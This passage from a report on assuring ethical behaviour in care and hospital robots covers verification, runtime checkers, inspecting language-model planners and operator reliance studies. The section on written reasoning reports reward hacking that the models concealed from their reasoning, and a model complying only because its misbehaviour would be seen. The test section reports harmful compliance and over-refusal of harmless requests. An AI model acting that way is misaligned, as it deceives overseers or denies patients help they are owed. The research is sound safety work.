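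The monitor took 1.84 milliseconds per event for the rover, but it scales badly. For an artificial model with 200 states, it needed more than six minutes of preparation and then about 0.7 seconds per event. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this to the current implementation rather than the design. They also note that the monitor doesn't account for physical or sensing failures that the model leaves out. For example, if the camera misses the fall, the monitor will classify fetching pasta as correct behavior.

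For these reasons, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on hazardous workplaces, recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Proofs cover every case but may need simplified models. Physical tests are realistic but can't cover everything, and simulations fall between the two. Results from each method should help correct the others. The white paper also recommends that a learned classifier should never control a machine's movements directly, and that a simpler "governor", which engineers can analyse, should check its output first. A governor for the care robot could reject the label "responsive" unless the microphone had picked up a voice.

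### Errors of translation

People state a moral expectation in conversation, and others turn it into a rule, a logical formula, a design and finally a robot's program. Each step can change the meaning. For example, the summary of the ALMI guardrail left out the test of responsiveness, and "unless" has two readings.

Automation can make some of these steps safer. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses fixed templates to turn structured requirements into formal statements that software can check, so engineers don't have to write each one by hand. The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Existing tools can also generate the robot's program from a RoboChart design that has passed its check. Calinescu and colleagues expect the guarantee to then hold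 for the working robot. Generating the program this way should prevent most copying mistakes, provided that the generator is correct and nobody edits the program afterwards.

The connection between the program and the sensors is harder to automate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) argues that each component should have a contract stating its assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. Engineers can then check whether each component's guarantees meet the next one's assumptions. The paper adds that the guarantees are meaningful only if the information keeps its meaning as it passes between components. For example, the fall rule uses the word "responsive", while the detector might report a sound louder than 40 decibels. Both components could meet their contracts even if the robot mistook a groan for an answer.

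No proof can establish that the family meant a sound of 40 decibels by "responsive", but the daughter could learn a good deal by lying on the kitchen floor and groaning to see how the machine responds.

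## What can be inspected when the planner is a learned model

The daughter can test any robot by groaning on the kitchen floor, but what else she can check depends on how the robot plans. Many new agents plan with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. The model receives instructions and a description of the room, and returns an action. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, none of which is a rule about refusals that an inspector could read.

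An inspector can still examine six things. The daughter may be able to read the first on a website, but often only the company that made the model has access to the last. The right-hand column gives an invented example of what each might contain after the woman refuses help.

| What an inspector can examine | Example |
|---|---|
| Principles and instructions | "Respect the user's decisions about her care" |
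| Proposed plan | Ask again, wait ten minutes, message the daughter |
| Action log | 21:04 asked; 21:14 sent message |
| Written reasoning | "She sounds alert, so I will wait" |
| Behaviour in tests | Called an ambulance in 12 of 300 staged refusals |
| Internal workings | Several billion numbers |

### Principles and instructions

Some AI companies publish principles for their models, and a robot's maker normally adds instructions for the job. These texts show how the companies want the robot to behave, and the daughter can object to them before she lets the robot into the house. If the robot later behaves differently, she can cite them in a complaint.

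But the texts don't guarantee how the model will behave. Drechsler and Plump point out that constitutional AI, a training method, uses written principles mainly to produce critiques, revisions and preferences for the model to learn from. Such training can make a behaviour rare without ruling it out. The model may also fail to follow its instructions, even though it processes them just before it acts.

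Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested one such instruction. They put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and told them to do harmful things. For the 17 models that complied most often, they added a reminder to be a responsible AI and avoid harmful content, once before the robot's instructions and once after the harmful request. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, or by about 15 of the 270 requests. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless requests, up from 7%.

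The reminder was vague and contained no principles of medical ethics, so a specific rule, such as never giving one patient's medicine to another, might work better. The 17 models were also the worst in the study. Still, a reassuring sentence in a robot's instructions is weak evidence by itself, and an inspector who finds one should ask how the robot behaves without it.

### Plans and logs

In Nakao and Takemoto's simulation, the model must choose one of 11 skills, such as going to a location or picking up an object, and state its choice in a fixed format. A nurse or a program can read that choice before the robot moves. This shows what the robot is about to do, whatever the model's reasons, but it may not show whether the action is right. For example, one of the harmful requests is to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine, which could be routine if a doctor asked for it.

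The model also chooses one step at a time and sees the result before choosing the next, so there may never be a whole plan to inspect. Going to the medication cart, picking up a box and going to patient A all look harmless until someone notices that the box has patient B's name on it. Lindner and colleagues' tests apply to complete plans, so they could not be used without one.

An action log shows the whole sequence of actions, but only after the system has taken them. Bisson and colleagues want the record for medical agents to include inputs, outputs, reasoning and exchanges between agents, though they recognise that this could overwhelm an ethics committee.

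A log can prove that the robot sent no message before 21:14, but not that the woman refused help, because the entry "user refused" may be the model's own summary of a mumble. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the views of researchers who met in Crete, calls for every item in an agent's memory to carry its source and time. An inspector could then check the entry against the recording.

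### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is probably the most tempting thing to inspect, since it reads like a person explaining a decision, and it is often informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read another's reasoning while it worked on programming tasks. They found this can catch cheating far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

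Training can change what a model writes without making it behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

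*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any product. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them.

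If the 26% reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An inspector who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

A few invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a shortcut earns the model 10 points, honest work earns 6 because it often fails, and mentioning a shortcut loses 5 points. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 5, less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still earns 10. Training therefore rewards the model most for taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the text. Without the penalty, a shortcut earns 10 whether or not the model mentions it, so training doesn't reward leaving it out.

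This matters to anyone who would rely on a robot because its stated reasons are good. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and never mentions one it hasn't taken. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, then when a transcript mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one is about 1.2%. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance is about 3.9%. Such a transcript is evidence of good behaviour in both cases, but the remaining risk is three times as high in the second, and the inspector can't tell from the transcript which case applies. She would have to know how the company trained the model, and the company might not know this itself, since Google's penalty was an accident.

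Bremner and colleagues hoped to show that a robot acts for the right reasons. That is feasible for a planner that applies a written rule, because the rule is part of how it chooses actions. A language model's stated reason is another output, so someone has to show separately that it matches the process that produced the action.

The mismatch can also arise without any penalty on the reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models with a standard penalty for drifting from their original outputs. The models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem legitimately.

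METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research which found that written reasoning is more dependable when the model can't do the task without it. This helps with long calculations, but less with the kitchen-floor case, where choosing between calling and waiting takes few steps. A model could probably make that choice without writing anything, then add reasons that played no part in it. Newer designs may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning.

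The AI company Anthropic therefore treats such transcripts cautiously when it investigates misbehaviour. Its researchers also consider what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changes in similar runs. They want to know whether the model missed a harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two need different safeguards. If the care robot leaves an unconscious woman on the floor, better hearing would help only if the robot had missed the harm.

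### Behaviour in tests

An inspector who can't rely on what a model writes can observe its behavior instead. Nakao and Takemoto's benchmark is the largest test of this kind for hospital robots. It simulates a patient room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. Its 270 harmful requests fall into nine categories, including delaying an emergency response, discriminating between patients, exposing private records and stealing drugs. A language model wrote most of the requests, and another checked that each would violate the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A third judged the responses by the same principles.

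The models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst. They refused theft and destruction fairly often but complied more often with requests that could pass for ordinary orders, such as ignoring an alarm or changing a machine's settings. Extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall, and 7 of 14 medical models did better than the general models they came from. Newer models did better, and the newest in the test dates from April 2026, so current rates may be lower.

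Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every request in a harmless form, to identify models that look safe because they refuse everything. On average, the models refused 11.9% of these. Across all the models together, refusals of harmful and harmless requests weren't related, but within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions that committed fewer violations also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused a third of them, which would make a robot it controlled less useful to patients.

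These figures are good evidence that many models need some other protection before they control a hospital robot, but they are less useful for estimating how often a particular robot would do harm. Nakao and Takemoto checked only 45 of the automatic judgements by hand, and switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models. Hospital staff would also seldom ask a robot to push a patient out of bed, so the rate of harm per working day would be much lower than the rate per harmful request.

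The benchmark also consists of requests that a robot should plainly refuse, and none of its categories covers a patient who turns down help for herself. "Don't call anyone" is close to one of the test's harmful requests, which is to ignore an emergency alarm. A model that always called for help could score perfectly on emergencies, but it would override the woman's refusal every time she fell.

A model that behaves well in a test may not do so in use if it can detect that it is being observed. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model told not to use code considers using it anyway, then concludes that it had better comply because its use of code would be visible. The action alone would have looked like simple obedience. Inspectors could reduce this problem by staging tests that resemble an ordinary evening or by sampling recordings from real homes.

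### Inside the model

Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic, with current techniques, to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model, although inspecting them should in principle show whether the model's reasoning is honest, since they contain everything that determines its choice. One reason, given by Tzitzikas and colleagues, is that formal verification needs an explicit description of the system, which agents built on language models don't have. Researchers can look for patterns of activity that tend to accompany deception, for example, and these may give useful warnings, but even a usually reliable warning sign is still statistical evidence.

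Models whose internals can be inspected may also behave worse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its weights, whereas companies keep the weights of proprietary models private. In Nakao and Takemoto's test, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Some hospitals may have to use open-weight models anyway, because privacy rules make it hard to send patient data to an outside company. But a regulator who insisted on access to the weights, which nobody can yet interpret, would have steered hospitals towards the models that behaved worse, at least among those tested.

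### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

If the language model can't be made readable, designers can use a hybrid design, in which the model proposes actions and a separate program with readable rules accepts, ranks or rejects them. The program that Drechsler and Plump use to rank actions by their ethical violations can serve as such a checker. Kitware's triage systems divide the work similarly, with a language model rating the options and a simple formula choosing among them.

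This works well when the rule concerns something the checker can observe directly. If every action passes through a program that compares the name on the medicine with the name on the bed, the robot won't give patient A a box marked for patient B, however persuasive the request. Engineers can prove this about the program without understanding the model.

The checker is weaker when the model also supplies the facts the checker relies on. Drechsler and Plump describe an assistant that can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and leave the choice to her. Their program prefers the second option only if the first has already been labelled as manipulative. Suppose the care robot tells the woman that her daughter will be heartbroken to find her like this. No sensor detects manipulation, so the label would probably have to come from a language model. If the same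 model proposed the sentence, the check depends on that model's assessment of its own output. A second model would help, though it might make the same mistakes.

A checker can also overlook harm that comes from doing nothing. When someone tells the robot to ignore an alarm, a model that complies may propose no action, which leaves a filter nothing to reject. Delayed emergencies were among the categories in which models did worst. The checker therefore needs both rules that block actions and rules that start them by a deadline, as the rehabilitation robot's runtime enforcer does.

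A checker also can't choose an option that isn't on the list it is given. If the model offers only "call an ambulance" and "go back to cooking", the checker will pick the better of the two, and the woman won't get the second conversation that a good carer would have tried. Designers could add a few standard options to every list, such as asking again or messaging the daughter.

### Checking ethics during training

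Drechsler and Plump want to bring the checks in much earlier. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might build a childlike machine and educate it, and Aydin and colleagues recently proposed teaching language models values from the start of training rather than adding them to a finished model. Drechsler and Plump call their own version formal raising. People write the values as ranked properties that software can check, and developers use the results throughout the model's development:

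- They turn situations that the software has judged into good and bad examples for training.
- They reward the model for satisfying the properties.
- They let the checker rank or remove candidate actions, and train the model on what happened.
- They turn conflicts and ties into harder lessons, or refer them to a human teacher.

The properties can cover sequences of events. For example, a human must authorise a dangerous action before the machine takes it, and the machine must delete private information when a task is over. A language model could draft such properties from policy documents, with software checking that they are consistent and human experts approving them. Drechsler and Plump also want security rules for the process, so that only authenticated teachers can change the priorities.

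The proposal would give inspectors a readable record of what the developers tried to teach, which is more than they get with most language models. So far, Drechsler and Plump have built a program that compares actions, but they report no model trained this way. They also acknowledge that a strict rule is hard to preserve when training turns it into one influence among many. A model trained on a million examples of respected refusals may still override a refusal.

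Mistakes in a property could also be hard to undo. One of Drechsler and Plump's illustrations is meant to require assistance within one or two steps of a threat to life. But in the hardware-design language they adapt, the operator they use normally requires assistance at both steps, so a robot that gave it only at the second would fail. They say that the exact wording depends on the version of the language. An engineer could correct this quickly in a separate checker. If developers had already used the property to mark the training examples, they would have to retrain the model and then test whether it still followed the mistaken rule.

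Google's training run also suggests that a model trained on the results of a check may learn to pass the check without meeting the requirement behind it. A property that penalised manipulative thoughts in the written reasoning would do deliberately what Google did by accident. Developers should probably keep some checks out of training, so that inspectors have at least one measure that the model hasn't learned to pass.

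### Proof for the checker, statistics for the model

Tzitzikas and colleagues recommend stating, for each thing an agent can do, whether the assurance is statistical, semantic or formal. For a hybrid care robot, the formal assurance might be a proof that the program controlling the telephone never dials within a minute of a recorded refusal, unless an alarm sounds. The semantic assurance would be that "refusal" means the same thing in the robot's memory as in the rule. There would still be only statistical assurance about whether the robot hears a refusal correctly and what the language model proposes after the minute is up.

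A family could reasonably rely on such a robot not to dial during that minute, provided that it registers refusals well. For the rest of the night they would rely on a test record, as supporters of tested performance recommend, and that record covers only one version of the model. Tzitzikas and colleagues state that evidence must still apply to the version in use. If the maker replaces the language model in March, the proof about the telephone still holds as long as the program and its connections stay the same, but someone has to stage the 300 refusals again.

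## Whether visible ethics leads people to rely well

A family may know a robot's rules, and which ones engineers have proved it follows, and still rely on the robot too much or too little. A visible constraint could make people more careful about the cases it doesn't cover, or reassure them so much that they stop checking. Researchers have studied parts of this question, mostly with systems that give advice.

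### A badge that raises trust

An operator can rely on a system too much or too little. Her over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong choices that she accepts, and her under-reliance rate is the share of its right choices that she rejects.

Suppose a controller supervises care robots in many homes at night. After each fall, the robot proposes either to call an ambulance or to wait, and she lets the proposal stand or reverses it. Out of 100 proposals, 80 are right. The maker then adds a badge to her screen that reads "ethical rules verified", and she becomes more trusting. With invented numbers, the results might be:

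| | Before the badge | After the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals she reverses | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Wrong proposals she accepts | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Total mistakes | 16 | 20 |

She now accepts 92 proposals instead of 72. The patients are worse off, and the robot would have made the same number of mistakes without supervision, but the badge would look like a success in a survey of her trust.

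If the robot were better and 99 of its 100 proposals were right, the same change in her two rates would cut her mistakes from about 15 to about 6. If all mistakes count equally, the badge reduces them only when the robot is right more than about 86% of the time, and she cannot tell from the badge whether it is.

### Measuring reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They warn that trust scores don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because people may trust it highly just because it agrees with them. Some measures of behaviour have a similar weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

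Most of the experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes when one of the two is right and the other wrong:

| First decision | AI's advice | The person keeps her decision | The person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
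| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the person keeps her decision, and relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which she switches. Someone who always adopts the advice scores 0% for self-reliance and 100% for AI reliance.

These scores leave out cases where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway, which provide little evidence of how she uses advice. Unfortunately, they also leave out cases where both are wrong. If the controller and the robot both mistake a groan for a refusal, she will accept a bad proposal and neither score will change.

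All these measures also assume that a person makes the final decision. If a robot has already called the ambulance, the controller has no decision left to change. A better measure for autonomous systems would be whether the controller looks into the cases that need it and leaves the others alone.

### What clinicians say they need

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz et al., 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at a health system in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. Of the respondents, 79% (95% confidence interval 67–88%) agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% (35–60%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

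Forty-five of the survey's 57 respondents (79%) said that understanding raises their trust, and the same number said that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, so at least 33 said both. These views are compatible if explanations raise trust only where the system deserves it, but a survey can't show whether that happens.

Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. Three-quarters of the clinicians would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The clinicians were a small group of volunteers, and the interviews that accompanied the survey used mock alerts rather than a working system.

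Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure. They conclude that clinicians want explanations mostly when the AI disagrees with them. This conclusion rests largely on one participant, who would look for an explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and the participant didn't, but probably not if they agreed. Others wanted a breakdown of the risk even when they agreed with it, so that they could act on the causes, for example by asking a social worker to find the patient housing.

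Checking the machine only when it does something surprising saves time, but it misses the mistakes that clinician and machine share. A controller with this habit would read the robot's rule about refusals if the robot did something odd, but not if she and the robot had both misheard the groan.

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals, who wanted local evidence that AI works. A senior cardiologist said there must be proof that a system "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist worried about advice based on American prescribing data, because bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics. Seventeen of the 22 feared that AI would give wrong but confident-sounding advice, which a junior doctor might find hard to challenge.

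*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found similar concerns among clinicians at a Danish online mental health clinic. The clinicians would trust a model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted continuing data on how well it performed.

Much of this is what supporters of tested performance recommend. The clinicians also want reasons, but for predictions and advice, which all four studies examined. The comment most relevant to written constraints came from a senior oncology nurse in Jordan, who said they couldn't evaluate an algorithm alone but would trust one if the hospital had verified it. If many operators feel this way, the hospital's reviewers have more need to read a robot's rules than its operators do.

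### What explanations do

Clinicians' behaviour is a better guide than their opinions, but few studies measure it well. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those asked people how much they trusted the system, 17 observed what they did, and only six used measures that compared trust with whether the system was right. (Some studies used more than one method.)

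Trust or willingness to use the system rose in 28 of the 57 studies. Eleven found that trust matched the system's competence, while ten found a poor match. For example, some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and others dismissed useful alerts. Strong and colleagues warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence that reliance is well calibrated.

Their findings on explanations are mixed too. Of 53 studies that included explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, such as more accurate diagnosis. But 22 found that the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or made the AI's output seem more certain than it was. Over-reliance was a particular problem when an explanation was very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) also cites clinical research in which fuller explanations could raise both trust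 and over-reliance.

The most useful studies deliberately vary whether the advice is correct. Strong and colleagues describe one in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This is good evidence that explanations can improve reliance, but not that they usually do.

Raees and Papangelis found that the more successful methods make people think. One is cognitive forcing, which can mean having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Explanations that gave similar examples or listed the most important features had no clear effect. Twenty of their 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the results may not apply to nurses. Still, the results suggest that the controller should say what she would do about a fall before her screen shows the robot's proposal and the rule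 behind it. That would slow her down, which is a real drawback on a busy night.

### Justifying an act by a norm

Explanations of ethical choices can cite values as well as causes. A robot that says "I didn't call because you told me not to" is explaining what it did, and if it adds that adults have a right to refuse help, it is also justifying its choice.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in which robots had to break one norm to uphold another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness better than plain explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The paper concludes that people blame a robot for the particular act while still believing it can make trustworthy decisions.

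A planner that uses written norms can report which norm determined its decision, which should encourage supporters of explicit constraints. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) tested explanations of this kind, and people found them easier to understand than two comparison versions. The type of explanation also affected how much people trusted the robot to obey norms in a principled way, although the advantage over one of the comparison versions fell just short of statistical significance.

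But citing a priority to explain a choice doesn't always restore trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues sent people on a simulated military mission with a human or robot partner that led them into danger. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. When it explained that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only ratings of its ability recovered. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

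The results may differ because Kox and colleagues' participants were on the mission themselves, whereas the people in the justification experiments were observers. If so, the daughter may accept the robot's justification more readily than her mother does. Another possible explanation is that speed is a weaker reason than a moral norm.

Two further studies suggest that moral trust behaves differently from trust in competence. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that people lost more moral trust in a robot when it lacked integrity, while mistakes of competence affected their trust in its performance. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot teammate in a firefighting game declined to help the player immediately. Its explanation helped trust recover over time, which is encouraging for care robots that must sometimes refuse a request.

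These experiments measured trust or perceived trustworthiness, and neither guarantees reliance. In another study, participants asked moral questions of Delphi, an AI system trained to answer them, through either a website or a humanlike robot. They rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy, but they hesitated to rely on such systems in the future. Their caution seems sensible because Delphi didn't justify its answers, and participants rated it lower for this.

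Measures of transparency also depend on impressions. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed a 26-item questionnaire with 1,223 participants to measure how explainable, legible and predictable a robot seems. They warn that transparency can lead to overtrust. A robot that gave clear but false reasons might score well on such a questionnaire, because people can rate only how understandable it seems.

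### A good reason for a bad decision

Suppose the care robot mistakes an unconscious woman's groan for "no", leaves her on the floor and tells the controller that it is respecting the woman's decision. The robot is applying a sound norm but has the facts wrong. A controller who believes strongly in the right to refuse help may be the least likely to check whether the woman refused it.

If a justification restores trust even among people who disagree with the robot, as the justification experiments suggest, it will sometimes do so when those people are right. The experiments don't report whether participants then accepted more bad decisions, so that danger is an inference, but it is consistent with the clinical finding that very reassuring explanations can lead to over-reliance.

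The more often the robot can justify a wrong decision as well as a right one, the less its justification should reassure the controller. Suppose the robot is right 80% of the time, and can cite a respectable norm for 95% of its right decisions and 90% of its wrong ones. Hearing the norm should raise her confidence from 80% to only 81%. Now suppose the robot also plays the recording it relied on, and she rejects the justification if the recording doesn't support it. If 95% of right decisions but only 30% of wrong ones pass this check, her confidence in a decision that passes should be about 93%.

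People reject some justifications. In an experiment Vonasch worked on, a robot offered people a cookie and $2, and explained that it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, so they suspected hidden costs, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. Such suspicion gives people some protection against clumsy excuses, but a language model can easily produce a reason that is plausible and false. A planner's true reason, such as "the second exception applied", may sound stranger.

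A written constraint therefore helps here only if the robot reports the rule its planner used and the facts that triggered it, so the controller can check whether the woman really refused.

### Telling people about a proof

Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, distinguish "hard" assurances, which help a system gain certification, from "soft" ones, which aim to affect users' trust. A proof about the robot's telephone is a hard assurance. Putting a badge on the controller's screen turns it into a soft one, but evidence that this affects users' trust is limited. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), trust labels for AI increased users' trust in one study and made no detectable difference in another.

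The closest experiment on proofs comes from finance. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had a human adviser. The other three had the same AI adviser with different descriptions:

| Description of the AI adviser | Average amount entrusted | Trust (out of 5) | Felt understanding (out of 5) |
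|---|---|---|---|
| No quality check mentioned | €51,673 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| An outside body had certified it | €54,454 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Mathematicians' methods had proved it correct | €56,020 | 3.04 | 3.30 |

Neither the amounts nor the trust scores differed significantly. A rough calculation from the spread of the amounts suggests that the proof's true effect could be between a fall of about €3,000 and a rise of about €12,000, so a modest benefit is still possible. The only clear effect was that people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, which is slightly worrying because the description told them very little about how it worked.

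Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. The investment's performance affected trust much more than the type of adviser did. Participants seem to have judged the adviser by its results, as supporters of tested performance would recommend, but based on only one investment.

The study is relevant because participants handed over a decision instead of taking advice, and because the proof was about whether the adviser would respect their preferences. But the participants weren't professionals and didn't risk real money. Everyone in a group also saw the same adviser, so the study measured how much people relied on the adviser, but not whether they relied on it when it was right.

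People may get more from a proof if they can see what it proves. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical arguments into a form that a computer can check. When the system marked a whole argument as verified, students who had doubted it didn't immediately become more confident, but their confidence rose substantially once they had checked that each translated step matched what they meant. This suggests that the daughter should see how the robot would apply its rule to some familiar cases, rather than just being told that engineers have verified it, because she might then notice that the rule treats a groan as an answer.

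### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown operators a verified ethical constraint and measured whether they relied on the system more appropriately. DARPA's In the Moment trials measured whom medics would delegate to, but not whether the delegated decisions were right.

A suitable experiment could use the controller's job. Researchers would recruit nurses, carers and emergency call handlers, and give each of them 50 recorded falls to supervise. The robot's choices would be identical for everyone, and only the information on the screen would differ between four groups:

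- no information about the robot's ethics;
- a badge saying that its ethical rules are verified;
- the text of the rule about refusals;
- the text, together with what engineers have and haven't proved, such as that the robot won't dial for a minute after a recorded refusal, but not that it hears refusals correctly.

The robot would make the right choice in 30 cases. In another 10, it would follow a rule that had a gap, such as when a woman refuses help and then passes out. In the last 10, the rule would be adequate but the robot would mishear the patient. Researchers would use only cases where patients, carers and clinicians had already agreed on the right answer, so that a disputed answer couldn't count as an operator's mistake.

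Operators could let each choice stand or open the recording and decide for themselves. Opening it would take time they needed for other homes. Letting a wrong choice stand would count as over-reliance, and opening the recording when the choice was right would count as under-reliance.

If supporters of visible constraints are right, operators who read the rule should catch more of its gaps than those who see nothing. They might notice that the robot checks for responsiveness only once. Operators can't tell from the text alone that the robot has misheard someone, so any improvement in those cases should come from telling them the limits of the proof. If the critics are right, the badge will make operators open fewer recordings of every kind, and the rule's text may do the same.

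The experiment wouldn't need to be unusually large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 30% to 20% between two groups, researchers would need about 290 relevant decisions in each. If each operator made ten such decisions, and all the decisions were independent, that would take about 30 operators per group. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so a more realistic figure might be 80 per group, or about 320 across four groups. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, though nurses would be harder to recruit than online volunteers.

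The trial's main weakness is that its robot was wrong in two cases out of five, which would make anyone wary. In a real control room, errors would be rarer and operators would have more time to grow complacent. A longer trial with rare errors would cost much more, but it would show whether operators still read the rule after the first week.

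## Who judges compliance, and by what standard

An experiment on reliance can leave out the cases on which patients, carers and clinicians disagree, but hospitals and families have to deal with those cases, so somebody has to decide whether a robot behaved as it should.

### Three questions about one request

The rehabilitation robot with nine ethical rules has one about data. It shares a patient's data on request, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. Suppose a patient who has never given consent collapses, and a paramedic asks the robot for her glucose readings. People could ask whether the robot followed its rules, whether the rule was right, and whether the act was acceptable. The answers can differ:

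| What happens | Did the robot follow its rules? | Was the rule right for this case? | Was the act acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot refuses the paramedic | Yes | No | No |
| A software fault makes it give the paramedic the readings | No | No | Yes |
| Another patient consents to sharing with her doctor, and the robot mistakes her brother for the doctor | Yes, according to its log | Yes | No |

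Engineers can usually tell whether a robot followed its rules if its log is accurate. The enforcer's 750 matching tests checked only this. Whether a rule is right depends on the people it affects, and engineers have no special authority on that question. To judge what the robot did, a person needs to know both what happened and what would have been right, so someone who is good at checking logs may still be a poor judge.

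### A split among experts

The four computing researchers who reviewed the robot's rules disagreed about the data rule. One thought the consent clause reflected a legal requirement and didn't promote the patient's autonomy. Two others read it as protecting her autonomy. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, the research team had linked the clause to autonomy, but changed the link to match the single reviewer's view.

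The change relabelled the rule without altering the robot's behaviour, but the label could matter when someone adds an exception for paramedics. If consent is a legal requirement, the exception should come from the law, and European data protection law allows people to use health data to save the life of someone who can't consent. If the rule protects autonomy, the exception should depend on what this patient would have wanted, and she may have told the staff never to share her records. Both readings are probably right, since the law on consent exists largely to protect autonomy.

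One reviewer also pointed out that the rule involves two people, the patient and whoever asks for the data, and that a principle might apply to either. The team then recorded whom each principle concerns. But the team adopted a suggestion only if all its own members agreed, so the designers made the final decision about their own rules.

### Deceiving someone who is sorting pills

Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked the public and ethics experts whether it is acceptable to deceive an older adult who makes mistakes and gets frustrated while learning to sort pills, if the deception keeps them engaged. For comparison, the survey also asked about letting a frustrated child win at the board game Connect Four.

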